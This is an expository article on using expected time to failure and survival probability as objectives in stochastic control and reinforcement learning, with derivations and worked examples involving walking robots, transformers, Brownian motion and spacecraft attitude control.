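# Expected time to failure and survival probability as objectives in optimal control and reinforcement learning

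## Failure times, survival curves and the safety constraints they replace

Stochastic control is the study of how to steer systems subject to random disturbances. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods by which a program learns to steer through trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Both fields usually treat safety as a constraint, requiring the system to stay out of certain states while it pursues some other goal. When the disturbances mean that no controller can rule out failure, an alternative is to make safety itself the goal. The controller then maximizes either the expected time to failure, which engineers call the mean time to failure (MTTF), or the probability of surviving a given period. These goals are called survival objectives.

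### A walking robot on rough ground

A two-legged robot walking on uneven terrain illustrates the parts of the problem. *Metastable Walking Machines* (Byl and Tedrake, 2009) simulates a *compass gait* walker, which has two rigid legs hinged at the hip, a motor at the hinge and a fixed push from the toe at every step. The *state*, measured just after a foot lands, consists of the horizontal and vertical distances between the feet and how fast the legs are turning. The *action*, which the controller picks once per step, is the angle between the legs that the hip motor aims for. A *policy* is a rule that chooses an action from the current state, and sometimes from the time as well. The terrain is random, with the height of each new foothold relative to the last drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution.

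Byl and Tedrake represent all falls by a single state that the robot never leaves. Other problems may have many such states. The set of all failure states is the *failure set* $F$, and every other state is *safe*. Failure here is *absorbing*, meaning that the process stops and earns no further reward. The *reward* is one for every step without a fall, which Byl and Tedrake write equivalently as a cost of minus one. States, actions, rewards, and transition probabilities that depend only on the current state and action make up a *Markov decision process*, the standard model in both optimal control and reinforcement learning.

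With Gaussian footholds, the robot is certain to fall eventually, but it can walk for a very long time first. Byl and Tedrake call this behaviour *metastable*, a term from physics, because it isn't stable but calling it "unstable" would be misleading.

### Time to failure, survival probability and hazard

For a system that starts in a safe state at time 0, the *time to failure* $T$ is the first step at which the state lies in $F$. Zhang and Hu's *An ODE Comparison Theorem* defines the same quantity for systems that move continuously under Brownian noise, as the first moment the state leaves a bounded safe region. The paper calls it the exit time, and it is also known as the first passage time.

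$T$ varies from run to run even under a fixed policy, so a full description of how the policy fares is a curve. The *survival probability* is

$$S(t) = P(T > t),$$

the probability that no failure has occurred by time $t$. It starts at 1 and never rises. The *hazard* is the probability of failing in the next step given survival so far:

$$h(t) = P(T = t+1 \mid T > t) = 1 - \frac{S(t+1)}{S(t)}.$$

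Either one determines the other, since surviving $t$ steps means getting through each of them in turn, and so $S(t) = (1-h(0))(1-h(1))\cdots(1-h(t-1))$.

The expected time to failure also comes straight from the curve. Count one for every time $t = 0, 1, 2, \dots$ at which the system has not yet failed. A run that fails at step $T$ collects exactly $T$ of these ones. The average contribution of time $t$ is the probability of being unfailed at $t$, which is $S(t)$. Adding up over all times gives

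$$E[T] = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} S(t).$$

The expected time to failure is the area under the survival curve. Therefore, if an agent receives a reward of one for each safe step, its expected total reward without discounting equals its expected time to failure.

With a constant hazard of 1% a step, $S(t) = 0.99^t$, and summing this geometric series gives a mean time to failure of $1/0.01 = 100$ steps. The chance of lasting 10 steps is $S(10) = 0.904$, but the chance of lasting 100 steps is only $S(100) = 0.366$. More than half of all runs end by step 69, and a minority of long runs raises the mean. *First Passage Value* (Saglam and Byl, 2014) gives the spread for any constant probability $\lambda$ of surviving a step. The mean is $1/(1-\lambda)$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{\lambda}$ times the mean, which is 99.5 steps here. When failures are rare, this standard deviation is nearly as large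 as the mean, so a single run is very weak evidence about the average. The mean alone does not determine the spread, since a device that always failed at exactly step 100 would have the same mean and a standard deviation of zero.

### Three kinds of safety constraint

Most work on safe reinforcement learning optimizes some other objective, such as speed, and treats safety as a constraint. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven common formulations of that constraint. Three kinds are enough for a comparison with survival objectives.

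A *hard constraint* requires that the system never fail, that is, $P(T = \infty) = 1$. This is reasonable when the disturbances are bounded and the controls are strong enough to cancel them. Under Gaussian noise it is very demanding, and proofs that a method satisfies it can be wrong. *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) uses a toy example to refute a 2021 theorem that promised safety with probability one. The paper also proves such a guarantee for a related method, but whether it can hold depends on how fast the ratio of steered motion to noise diverges. That ratio cannot diverge for a motor with a maximum torque and noise that never dies away.

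A *chance constraint* limits the probability of failure within $H$ steps to at most $\delta$, that is, $P(T \le H) \le \delta$, or equivalently $S(H) \ge 1-\delta$. *Safety-Critical Control for Discrete-time Stochastic Systems with Flexible Safe Bounds* (2025) considers exit probability over a finite horizon because safety with probability one is difficult to ensure. The constraint is hard to compute with because it applies to the whole run at once, and Wachi and colleagues report that most earlier work approximates it or adds assumptions. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues extended a constrained learning method to handle it directly, but their experiments on real robots do not meet all the assumptions of their theory.

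An *expected-cost constraint*, the usual constraint in a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), limits the total cost of a run on average. Each step may incur a cost $c$, and the policy must satisfy $E[\sum_t c(s_t,a_t)] \le d$. As *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, this does not guarantee that any particular run stays below $d$.

A chance constraint is easy to confuse with a constraint on expected cost. If every step spent in an unsafe state has a cost of one, the probability of ever entering such a state is at most the expected cost. Wachi and colleagues use this inequality to replace a chance constraint with a more tractable one. Holding the expected cost below $\delta$ therefore holds the failure probability below $\delta$ too, but the converse is false. Suppose that one run in a hundred enters the unsafe region and stays for 50 steps. The failure probability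 is 1%, but the expected cost is 0.5, so a cost limit of 0.01 would rule out a policy that meets a 1% chance constraint exactly. Mestres and colleagues also stress that the two formulations are not equivalent. They coincide when failure is absorbing and the cost is incurred only once, at the moment of entry, because the expected cost is then $P(T \le H)$.

All three constraints divide policies into acceptable and unacceptable, and only the other reward determines the choice among the acceptable ones. Under a 1% limit, a policy that fails in 0.9% of runs beats one that fails in 0.1% if it is slightly faster. If every policy breaks the limit, the problem has no solution, and the constraint does not rank failing after an hour above failing after a second. A survival objective ranks every policy, even if they all eventually fail, and requires no threshold.

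The drawback is that these objectives count only survival unless the designer adds other goals. Zhang and Hu add control effort as a constraint, maximising a measure of expected exit time under a cap on total effort. They also state the reverse problem, finding the least effort that achieves a required exit time, and solving either problem solves the other. A fixed penalty for failure works differently, trading survival against the other reward at a set rate.

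### Repeated risk rules out certain safety

The case for survival objectives rests on an elementary result. Suppose there are a number of steps $n$ and a probability $e > 0$ such that, from every safe state and under every policy, the chance of failing within the next $n$ steps is at least $e$. Divide time into blocks of $n$ steps. Whatever happened earlier, a system that is still safe at the start of a block gets through it with probability at most $1-e$. Surviving $k$ blocks means doing this $k$ times in a row, so

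$$S(kn) \le (1-e)^k.$$

The right-hand side goes to zero as $k$ grows, so every policy eventually fails with probability one.

The same inequality caps the expected time to failure. Within a block the survival curve is never higher than at the block's start, so the $n$ terms of the sum that belong to block $k$ (counting from zero) add up to at most $n(1-e)^k$. Summing over blocks,

$$E[T] \le n\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}(1-e)^k = \frac{n}{e}.$$

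This is textbook material. Probability notes from UC San Diego use the same grouping into blocks to show that a random process reaches a target set in finite expected time.

A toy example from Saglam and Byl, with no actions, shows why the argument uses blocks of steps. A coin lands heads 1% of the time, and failure means two heads in a row. The flip right after a tail cannot cause failure, so no positive lower bound $e$ on the failure probability holds for every single step. Over two flips, the chance of failure is at least $0.01^2 = 0.0001$ from any position, so the expected time to failure is at most $2/0.0001 = 20{,}000$ flips. The exact expected time, starting from a tail, is 10,100 flips.

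MIT OpenCourseWare slides on dynamic programming state nearly the same premise, under the name "termination inevitable", for problems in which the process ends at a special state. Lecture notes from Polytechnique Montréal call a single policy *proper* if it has a positive chance of reaching that state within a fixed number of steps from every start. Termination is usually the goal in those problems, so a policy that never reaches the special state is undesirable, but such a policy is desirable when that state represents failure.

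With finitely many states and actions, an iterative procedure finds the states from which a policy can keep the system safe forever. It first removes every safe state where each available action has some chance of causing immediate failure. It then removes every state where each action has some chance of leading to failure or to a removed state, and repeats this step until nothing changes. If any states remain, a policy that keeps the system among them is safe forever, and a hard constraint makes sense there. If none remain, every policy has a chance of at least $p^N$ of failing within $N$ steps, where $N$ is the number of safe states and $p$ is the smallest non-zero transition probability, so the result applies. The value $p^N$ may be extremely small, which makes the upper bound on expected time to failure extremely large, but no policy can guarantee safety forever.

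In a system with infinitely many states, some risk at every step does not guarantee that failure is certain or that the expected time to failure is finite. If the system can drift ever further from danger, so that its hazard at time $t$ is $1/(t+2)^2$, the product of the per-step survival probabilities converges to $1/2$ and half of all runs never fail. If the hazard is instead $1/(t+2)$, the survival probability is $1/(t+1)$. Failure is then certain, but the expected time to failure is infinite because the sum of the survival curve diverges. The floor $e$ excludes both cases because it is the same from every state and at every time.

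For the walking robot, the floor comes from the tails of the Gaussian distribution of step heights. Suppose that no policy can get the robot over a rise of more than 5 cm, and that step heights have a standard deviation of 1 cm. The chance of a rise that large is about one in 3.5 million at each step, so $n = 1$ and no policy averages more than about 3.5 million steps before a fall.

Policies can still differ widely below that ceiling. On ground with a 1 cm standard deviation, Byl and Tedrake computed an expected 76 steps before a fall for a policy that knows only the statistics of the terrain, and 12,000 for one that also uses the height of the next foothold. A walker that can sense the next foothold could follow either policy, since it can ignore that information. If the hazard is roughly constant in each case, the chance of completing 1,000 steps is about two in a million under the first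 policy and 92% under the second. At a standard deviation of 0.5 cm, the expected number of steps is around ten thousand under the first policy and over a billion under the second. Byl and Tedrake calculated these averages from the transition probabilities of a discretised model, rather than by observing a robot for that many steps.

In *On the mechanical contribution of head stabilization to passive dynamics*, Benallegue, Laumond and Berthoz (2020) simulated a walker on ground whose slope changes at random. On any such ground, the probability of a fall tends to 1 as the walker continues. With slopes varying by 0.01 radians, the walker averaged 23 steps before falling when its neck was rigid and several million when controlled neck joints kept its head upright. The two versions differ in their bodies as well as their control policies. Still, a constraint requiring certainty that the walker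 never falls would not distinguish between them, because neither can satisfy it.

Choosing between policies that all fail requires reducing each survival curve to a number, and there are three main ways to do this. The *expected time to failure* is the area under the curve. *Survival to a fixed horizon* is the curve's height at one chosen time. The *long-run failure rate* is the exponential rate at which the curve falls to zero over long times. Zhang and Hu favour the expected time to failure because the probability of staying safe over a horizon is hard to compute when the state has many dimensions. If every policy had a constant hazard, the policy with the lowest hazard would be best by all three criteria.

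## Maximising the expected time to failure

The expected time to failure is often the easiest of the three criteria to compute, because the expected remaining time depends only on the current state and the policy. Friedman and Yavin (1977), in *Optimal controls that maximize the expectation of first passage time*, posed this objective for nonlinear systems subject to random noise.

### The equation for the best policy

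Fix a policy $\pi$ and let $V_\pi(x)$ be the expected time to failure from state $x$. In a failure state this is zero. From a safe state the system spends one step and then faces the same problem again from wherever it lands, so

$$V_\pi(x) = 1 + \sum_y P(y \mid x, \pi(x))\,V_\pi(y).$$

This gives one linear equation for each safe state, which a computer can solve directly. For the best policy, a maximum over actions replaces the fixed choice:

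$$V(x) = 1 + \max_a E[V(X_1) \mid X_0 = x,\ a] \quad \text{for } x \notin F, \qquad V(x) = 0 \quad \text{for } x \in F.$$

This is the Bellman equation, the standard recursion of *dynamic programming*, with a reward of one per step and no discounting.

The best policy doesn't need to depend on time. There is no deadline, so a system in state $x$ at step 500 has the same prospects as one that starts in $x$, and the 500 steps already survived add the same constant to every policy's expected time to failure.

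To prove this, suppose again that every policy has a chance of at least $e$ of failing within any $n$ steps, so that $V$ is at most $n/e$. Take any policy, even one that uses a clock or remembers the whole past. By the Bellman equation, each step adds one to the elapsed time and lowers the value of $V$ at the current state by at least one on average. After $t$ steps, therefore,

$$E[\min(T,t)] + E[V(X_t)\,;\,T>t] \le V(x),$$

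where the second term counts only the runs that are still safe. That term is never negative, so no policy has an expected time to failure above $V(x)$. A policy that always takes a maximizing action loses exactly one per step, which turns the inequality into an equality. The second term is then at most $(n/e)\,S(t)$, and this goes to zero. The policy therefore attains $V(x)$, and it looks only at the current state.

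*Value iteration* computes $V$ by starting from $V_0 = 0$ and repeatedly applying the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. After $k$ rounds, $V_k(x)$ is the largest achievable expectation of $\min(T,k)$, the time to failure capped at $k$. These values rise towards $V$, but $V_k$ cannot exceed $k$, so reaching an expected time of a billion steps takes at least a billion rounds. *Policy iteration* avoids this problem. It solves the linear equations for one policy, switches each state to the action with the highest expected $V_\pi$ at the next state, and repeats until the policy stops improving.

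A symmetric random walk is an example of the equation with no choice of action. A marker on the integers moves one place left or right with equal probability and fails on reaching $-m$ or $m$. The expected time to failure from $x$ is $V(x) = m^2 - x^2$. The average of $V$ over the two neighbours of $x$ is $m^2 - x^2 - 1$, and adding one for the step taken gives $V(x)$. Since $V(0) = m^2$, doubling the distance to failure from the middle of the range quadruples the expected time.

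### Supervisors for systems that jump between states

The same linear equations apply to *discrete-event systems*. These are machines with finitely many states that change state at irregular moments, when events occur such as a part wearing out or a crew finishing a repair. A *supervisor* is a controller that can disable some events but not others. In *Supervisory control to maximize mean time to failure in discrete event systems*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) design supervisors that maximise the average time to failure while still letting the system visit every state it needs for its work.

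They assume that the waiting time for each event has an exponential distribution with a known mean. Let $\lambda_{ij}$ be the rate of moving from state $i$ to state $j$, and let $r_i$ be the total rate of leaving $i$. The system waits in $i$ for $1/r_i$ on average and then moves to $j$ with probability $\lambda_{ij}/r_i$. Its mean time to failure $\eta_i$ therefore satisfies

$$\eta_i = \frac{1}{r_i} + \sum_{j \notin F} \frac{\lambda_{ij}}{r_i}\,\eta_j.$$

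Let $A$ be the matrix of rates among the safe states, with $-r_i$ on the diagonal. The equations become $A\eta = -\mathbf{1}$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so $\eta = -A^{-1}\mathbf{1}$. Lin and colleagues also show that the mean of the squared failure time is $2A^{-2}\mathbf{1}$, which together with $\eta$ gives the standard deviation.

The example is a 220 kV transformer with three working states: normal, needing a minor overhaul and needing a major overhaul. If nobody overhauls it, a transformer in the major state fails at a rate of 0.0981 per year, so it lasts $1/0.0981 = 10.19$ years on average. One in the minor state deteriorates to the major state at a rate of 0.31 and fails at a rate of 0.0951, so it lasts $(1 + 0.31 \times 10.19)/0.4051 = 10.27$ years. A normal transformer stays normal for $1/1.23 = 0.81$ years on average, then goes to the minor state two times in three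 and to the major state otherwise, so its expected time to failure without overhauls is 11.1 years. Allowing major overhauls raises this to 15.1 years, and allowing both kinds raises it to 49.8. Allowing repair or replacement doesn't change the expected time to failure, because both come after a failure.

To find the best supervisor, the method starts from the required states and tries the optional ones in turn, from least to most failure-prone, keeping each one that doesn't lower the mean time to failure. The proof that this finds the optimum assumes that if a better supervisor contains an optional state missing from the one found, adding that state to the required states alone also raises the mean time. Two maintenance procedures that help only in combination would violate this assumption, and the search could then miss them. Searching all combinations would avoid this, but their number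 doubles with each optional state.

### Continuous motion and the Brownian example

For a system that moves continuously, the sum over next states becomes a differential equation. Suppose that a one-dimensional state follows

$$dX_t = b(X_t, a)\,dt + \sigma\,dB_t,$$

where $B$ is Brownian motion, $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise and the *drift* $b$ is the average velocity that results from action $a$. Over a short time $dt$ the Bellman argument gives $V(x) = dt + \max_a E[V(X_{dt})]$. The drift changes $V$ by $b V' dt$ on average. The noise has mean zero but variance $\sigma^2 dt$, so the curvature of $V$ contributes another $\tfrac12\sigma^2 V'' dt$. The combination

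$$\mathcal{L}^a V = b(x,a)\,V'(x) + \tfrac12\sigma^2 V''(x)$$

is the *generator* applied to $V$, meaning the average rate at which $V$ changes along the motion. Subtracting $V(x)$ from both sides and dividing by $dt$ leaves

$$\max_a \mathcal{L}^a V(x) + 1 = 0 \ \text{ inside the safe region}, \qquad V = 0 \ \text{ on its boundary}.$$

Under the best control, $V$ falls by one unit per unit of time on average, as in the discrete case. *Robustness of optimal control for controlled regime-switching diffusions with incorrect models* (2025) treats a broader class of problems, in which the system also jumps between modes and the controller minimizes a general cost up to the exit time. Under its assumptions, a policy that depends only on the current state is optimal if and only if its action attains the minimum in the corresponding equation at each point. That equation becomes the one above when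 the cost is minus one per unit of time, with no discounting and no cost at exit.

Without control, the expected time $V(x)$ for unit Brownian motion ($\sigma = 1$) starting at $x$ to leave the interval $(-d, d)$ satisfies $\tfrac12 V'' + 1 = 0$. The solution that vanishes at both ends is $V(x) = d^2 - x^2$, so motion starting at 0 lasts $d^2$ on average, which is the continuous counterpart of the random walk result.

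Now let the controller choose any drift between $-u$ and $u$. To the right of the centre, $V$ decreases towards the boundary, so $V'$ is negative and the product $bV'$ is largest at $b = -u$. To the left, it is largest at $b = u$. The best policy is full drift towards the centre at all times. On the right half the equation becomes

$$\tfrac12 V'' - uV' + 1 = 0, \qquad V'(0) = 0, \qquad V(d) = 0,$$

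where the condition at 0 comes from symmetry. This is a first-order linear equation for the slope, with solution $V'(x) = (1 - e^{2ux})/u$. The slope is negative for every $x > 0$, which confirms that full drift inwards is the maximizing choice. Integrating from the centre to the boundary gives

$$V(0) = \int_0^d \frac{e^{2ux}-1}{u}\,dx = \frac{e^{2ud} - 1 - 2ud}{2u^2}.$$

For $d = 1$ the expected time is 1 without control, 2.19 with $u = 1$, 6.20 with $u = 2$ and 440 with $u = 5$. The formula tends to $d^2$ as $u$ shrinks to zero, and the exponential dominates for large $u$.

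With noise of strength $\sigma$, the same derivation gives an exponent of $2ud/\sigma^2$, so reducing the noise helps even more than strengthening the control. Halving the noise at $u = d = 1$ raises the expected time from 2.19 to about 371, whereas without control it rises only from 1 to 4. The walking robot shows similarly steep gains on smoother ground.

The exponential growth depends on the control acting in the same direction as the noise. Meerkov and Runolfsson (1988), in *Residence time control*, used the theory of rare large deviations to derive the conditions for linear systems with small white noise. If the controls can push in every direction in which the noise pushes, any residence time (their term for exit time) is achievable. If the noise also acts in some other direction, the achievable residence time has a limit, for which they give upper and lower estimates. For example,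 a cart would have such a limit if its motor changed its velocity while random jolts shifted its position directly, since the motor could correct a jolt only afterwards. Achieving arbitrarily long residence times also requires unlimited control forces. In the Brownian example, the maximum residence time is finite for each value of $u$.

Runolfsson (1988), in *Residence time control of systems subject to measurement noise*, showed that measurement noise also limits the residence time of a linear system. The maximum is then always finite, and the paper derived an upper bound on it and conditions for reaching that bound. Meerkov and Runolfsson, in *Output Aiming Control*, extended the theory from the whole state to a single output, such as the direction a device points, and applied it to aircraft and robots.

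### When control costs something

The Brownian controller pushes at full strength even very close to the centre, where pushing achieves almost nothing, because the objective does not penalise effort. Adding a penalty changes the policy, and how the penalty enters the problem determines which methods still work.

Zhang and Hu's optimal exit time problem limits $\int u(x)^2\,dx$, the squared effort integrated over the safe set. Unlike the energy used during a run, this integral weights every position equally, however often the state visits it. Dynamic programming no longer characterises the solution, because the Bellman equation optimises the action at each position separately, while under a shared limit, using more effort at one position leaves less for the others.

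Suppose the aim is to maximize $V(0)$. A small extra push at position $x$ changes $V(0)$ in proportion to the product of the slope of $V$ at $x$ and the expected time the state spends near $x$. At the optimum, the effort at each position is proportional to this product. The time spent near $x$ depends on the control everywhere else, so an equation that treats each position separately cannot determine it.

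Zhang and Hu solved an example on $(-a,a)$ with unit noise, minimising the total effort needed to achieve a required expected time to failure from the centre. The optimal control is close to zero around the centre and strongest roughly midway to the boundary. This follows from the product rule, because the slope of $V$ is zero at the centre and the time spent near a point is zero at the boundary. Raising the required time makes the control more aggressive.

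Their main theorem is that if the noise has constant strength, the two sides of the interval count equally and an optimal control exists, then at least one optimal control is mirror-symmetric, $u(-x) = -u(x)$. To prove it, they take an arbitrary control and its expected exit time $V$. For each level $\rho$, the positions with $V \ge \rho$ form an interval, which they slide until it is centred on 0. Stacking these intervals gives a symmetric function $V^*$ with the same distribution of values as $V$. They then move the effort along with the intervals, keeping the total the same, and show that the new control's expected exit time is at least $V^*$ at every position. The theorem halves the interval on which one has to search, and it made their example solvable. Earlier work had covered two or more dimensions by a method that fails in one dimension. An optimal control may not exist, but capping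 the control's strength at each position ensures that one does.

Symmetry also helps when the objective penalises effort per unit of time. Lefebvre and Zitouni (2012) found exact solutions for one-dimensional problems that are symmetric about the middle of the interval, but only approximate ones otherwise.

With a price per unit of time, dynamic programming works again, but there is a new difficulty. Lefebvre (2011), in *Maximizing the Mean Exit Time of a Brownian Motion from an Interval*, gives the controller a reward $\lambda$ for each unit of time survived and charges $\tfrac12 q_0 u^2$ for control. If the reward is too large, the best achievable total becomes infinite. The mechanism is easiest to see in a version that he and Peter Whittle had solved earlier, where the control simply adds a drift $b_0 u$ to unit Brownian motion on $(-d,d)$. Let $G(x)$ be the largest expected total of rewards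 minus costs. The Bellman equation is

$$\tfrac12 G'' + \max_u\left\{b_0 u\,G' - \tfrac12 q_0 u^2\right\} + \lambda = 0, \qquad G(\pm d) = 0.$$

The maximum is at $u = b_0 G'/q_0$. Writing $\varphi = \exp(b_0^2 G/q_0)$ then turns the equation into $\varphi'' = -\omega^2\varphi$ with $\omega = b_0\sqrt{2\lambda/q_0}$, whose solution is a cosine. From the centre,

$$G(0) = \frac{q_0}{b_0^2}\,\ln\frac{1}{\cos(\omega d)}.$$

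With $b_0$, $q_0$ and $d$ equal to 1, a reward of $\lambda = 0.5$ gives a net total of 0.62, a reward of 1 gives 1.86, and a reward of 1.2 gives 3.84. For the same rewards, the expected survival time under the best control rises faster, from 1.6 to 4.5 to about 30. At $\lambda = \pi^2/8 \approx 1.23$, the cosine reaches zero and the total is infinite.

The control in this problem has no maximum strength, so it can produce the drift $-\frac{\pi}{2d}\tan\frac{\pi x}{2d}$, which grows without limit near the boundary and keeps the state inside forever. The average control cost per unit of time is then $\pi^2 q_0/(8 b_0^2 d^2)$, which equals the threshold. If the reward per unit of time exceeds this cost, the expected net reward grows without limit. If the control had a maximum strength, there would be no threshold, because the expected survival time, and therefore the total reward, would be finite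 under every policy.

The function $\varphi$ is also an average over the *uncontrolled* motion, namely the expectation of $\exp(\omega^2 T/2)$. This shortcut is due to Whittle, and Lefebvre (1988), in *Utilisation de densites des premier passage en commande optimale stochastique*, extended it to a wider class of Gaussian processes. It fails for the 2011 problem, in which the drift is $b_0 x u$, so that control has little effect near the centre. There Lefebvre solves the dynamic programming equation directly, in terms of Bessel functions, and puts the threshold at

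$$\lambda_{\text{crit}} \approx \left(\frac{1.455}{d}\right)^4 \frac{q_0}{2b_0^2}.$$

With all constants equal to 1, the threshold is 2.24. Above it, the formula for the optimal control still gives values, but some of them push the state outwards, which cannot be optimal when the aim is to stay inside. For a fixed reward, the same relation gives the widest interval for which the problem has a finite answer. In a wider interval, the reward for staying inside forever exceeds the penalty for the control needed to do so.

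Another way to combine survival with running costs is to use separate controllers. *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (2026) uses a regular control to minimize an average cost and an emergency control solely to keep the state in the safe set. It also considers the case of unknown transition probabilities. Separating the controls avoids having to express survival time in units of cost, although both still act on the same system.

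### Drift counteraction

Failure can be inevitable without any randomness. A geostationary satellite that keeps correcting its orbit will run out of fuel and drift away from its assigned position. Engineers call the task of delaying such an exit *drift counteraction*. When the dynamics are deterministic, the next state $f(x,a)$ is known exactly, so the Bellman equation needs no expectation and becomes $V(x) = 1 + \max_a V(f(x,a))$. If the model is right, the controller can plan a whole sequence of actions in advance.

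Solving this equation on a grid of states becomes impractical when the state has many dimensions. *Continuous Optimization-Based Drift Counteraction Optimal Control* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes a spacecraft whose state has three angles, three rates of rotation and a spin rate for each of its *reaction wheels*, motorised wheels that turn it by spinning faster or slower. Earlier methods planned the sequence of control inputs using a yes-or-no variable for each time step to record whether the state was still within its limits, and the number of combinations grows very quickly with the length of the plan.

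Tang and colleagues replace each yes-or-no variable with a continuous one, $\epsilon_k \ge 0$, that measures how far the limits must stretch at step $k$. These amounts may never decrease over time, and the planner minimizes

$$\sum_{k=0}^{N} \theta^{N-k}\,\epsilon_k, \qquad \theta > 1,$$

where $N$ is the length of the plan. Early violations cost exponentially more than late ones. With the values used in the simulations, $\theta = 1.1$ and $N = 75$, a violation at step 24 weighs 129 times as much as an equal one at the last step. The planner therefore accepts larger violations later in order to postpone the first. Under two technical assumptions about how the solution responds to small changes, any global minimum has the latest possible first violation, provided that $\theta$ is large enough.

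Standard solvers guarantee only a local minimum. A further theorem shows that every local minimum is global if, from any feasible plan, a small enough step straight towards an optimal plan stays within the constraints. Linear dynamics with convex limits satisfy this condition. The spacecraft's dynamics are nonlinear, so the theorem doesn't automatically cover the simulations.

The simulated spacecraft has to hold its orientation for 150 seconds while sunlight exerts a small torque on it. In most runs, the limits on its tightest axes are a few thousandths of a radian. With three wheels at moderate speed, it stays within its limits for the full 150 seconds. When one wheel starts close to its maximum speed, the spacecraft first violates a limit at 48 seconds, after the controller has held one angle exactly at its limit for 40 seconds. Two wheels cannot produce a torque in every direction, and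 the Kepler space telescope had a similar problem after two of its four wheels failed. With two wheels, the simulated spacecraft still lasts the full 150 seconds in one configuration, but it lasts 84 seconds in another with weaker wheel acceleration. Tang and colleagues ran no other controller on these cases, so the times do not show how much the method improves on a simpler one.

### When the expected time is infinite

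If a policy has any positive chance of never failing, however small, its expected time to failure is infinite. The criterion therefore cannot rank such policies against each other.

Removing one end of the Brownian interval is enough to make the expected time to failure infinite. Let unit Brownian motion start at 1 and fail at 0, with no upper boundary and a constant upward drift $\mu$. The probability of ever failing is $e^{-2\mu}$, which is 13.5% for $\mu = 1$ and 1.8% for $\mu = 2$, but the expected time to failure is infinite in both cases. It is also infinite with no drift, even though failure is then certain, as in the earlier example of a slowly falling hazard. All three drifts are therefore equally good under this criterion, although the probability of failure ranges from 1.8% to 100%.

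In a system with finitely many states and actions, the best expected time to failure is infinite exactly when the system can reach a set of states in which some policy keeps it safe forever. The pruning procedure described earlier finds these states. A policy that reaches them and stays safe in 1% of runs then ties with one that does so in 99%, because both have an infinite expected time to failure. Value iteration diverges in this case, but $V_k(x)/k$ tends to the largest achievable probability of never failing from $x$, because $V_k(x)$ is the maximum expected value of $\min(T,k)$. A designer can therefore rank policies first by their probability of never failing.

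Another remedy is to cap the time that counts. Tang and colleagues count no time after the plan ends, so their objective remains well defined when the spacecraft can stay within its limits throughout. In a random system, the analogous objective is $E[\min(T,N)]$, which is at most $N$. It distinguishes two policies whose expected times to failure are both infinite if the areas under their survival curves up to time $N$ differ. The best action may then depend on how many steps remain, and the designer has to choose $N$. Discounting also keeps the total finite, without making the best policy depend on the time.

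## Maximising the probability of surviving to a fixed horizon

Many tasks have a natural end. A delivery robot, for example, has to stay upright only until it reaches the door. For such a task, the designer can fix a horizon of $N$ steps and maximise the survival probability $S(N)$. This probability is finite for every policy, and one very long run cannot compensate for many early failures.

### The backward recursion

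Let $\mathbf{1}_{\text{safe}}(x)$ be 1 if $x$ is a safe state and 0 if it is a failure state. Multiplied together along a run, these indicators give 1 if the system was safe at every step and 0 otherwise, so

$$S(N) = E\left[\prod_{k=0}^{N} \mathbf{1}_{\text{safe}}(X_k)\right].$$

Abate, Prandini and colleagues (2008), in *Probabilistic Reachability and Safety for Controlled Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, start from this expression and maximise it by dynamic programming. Write $p_n(x)$ for the highest attainable probability of surviving $n$ more steps from state $x$. With no steps left, $p_0(x)$ is 1 in every safe state and 0 in the failure set. For larger $n$, $p_n(x)$ is still 0 in the failure set, and in a safe state

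$$p_n(x) = \max_a E[p_{n-1}(X_1) \mid X_0 = x,\ a].$$

To derive the recursion, suppose the process starts in a safe state. The first indicator is then 1 and drops out of the product, leaving the same problem with $n-1$ steps left, starting from $X_1$. The probability of surviving those steps is at most $p_{n-1}(X_1)$, and a controller that acts optimally from $X_1$ attains this value. Averaging over $X_1$ and choosing the best first action gives the recursion. It resembles the equation for the expected time to failure, but without the 1 added at each step.

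A computer calculates $p_1$, then $p_2$, and so on up to $p_N$, storing the best action for every state and number of steps remaining. Abate and colleagues also write the problem as minimising the probability of failure, and prove that the corresponding recursion gives $1 - p_n$. Their model covers systems that combine continuous quantities with discrete modes. An optimal policy may not exist in such a system, but one always exists if the controller has finitely many actions.

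The best action can depend on the number of steps remaining because some actions increase the risk now but reduce it later. Suppose a robot stands on a crumbling ledge, where it has a 2% chance of falling at every step. It can jump to firmer ground, where the chance of falling is 0.1% per step, but the jump takes one step and fails 10% of the time. With $n$ steps left, the robot survives with probability $0.98^n$ if it stays and $0.9 \times 0.999^{n-1}$ if it jumps immediately. Staying is better with five steps left (90.4% against 89.6%), but jumping is better with six (89.6% against 88.6%). A policy that depends only on the robot's position therefore cannot make the best choice in both cases.

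In practice the best policy may depend only slightly on the time remaining. Abate and colleagues computed the policy most likely to keep two rooms between 17.5 and 22 °C for 60 steps of ten minutes each, with 6 °C outside and at most one room heated at a time. The heaters were unreliable. A command to switch worked 80% of the time, did nothing 10% of the time and put the system into the wrong mode the other 10%. The best commands were very similar at every step except the last few, so a controller that used the first step's rule throughout would be nearly optimal.

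### Testing whether a safety requirement is attainable

Before any constrained optimisation, the recursion can also be used to check whether a chance constraint $S(N) \ge 1-\delta$ can be satisfied from a starting state $x$. No policy satisfies it if $p_N(x) < 1-\delta$; otherwise, an optimal policy does, if one exists. Abate and colleagues call the set of starting states with $p_N(x) \ge 1-\delta$ the maximal probabilistic safe set. For the two rooms, they mapped this set at required probabilities from 50% to 97%, and the set of acceptable starting temperatures shrank as the requirement rose. In their simulations, the runs that left the comfortable range had started near its edge.

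Without such a test, when a learning algorithm keeps breaking its safety limit, it is hard to tell whether the limit is unattainable or the training went badly. A trained policy that survives 95% of the time shows that 95% is attainable, but only an upper bound on every policy's survival probability can show that 99% is not. Where the full recursion takes too much computation, a cruder bound may be enough. In the walking example, about one step in 3.5 million brings a rise that no policy can get over, so the chance of surviving a million steps is at most 75%. A requirement of 90% over that distance is therefore impossible to meet, and the designer has to change the robot, the route or the requirement.

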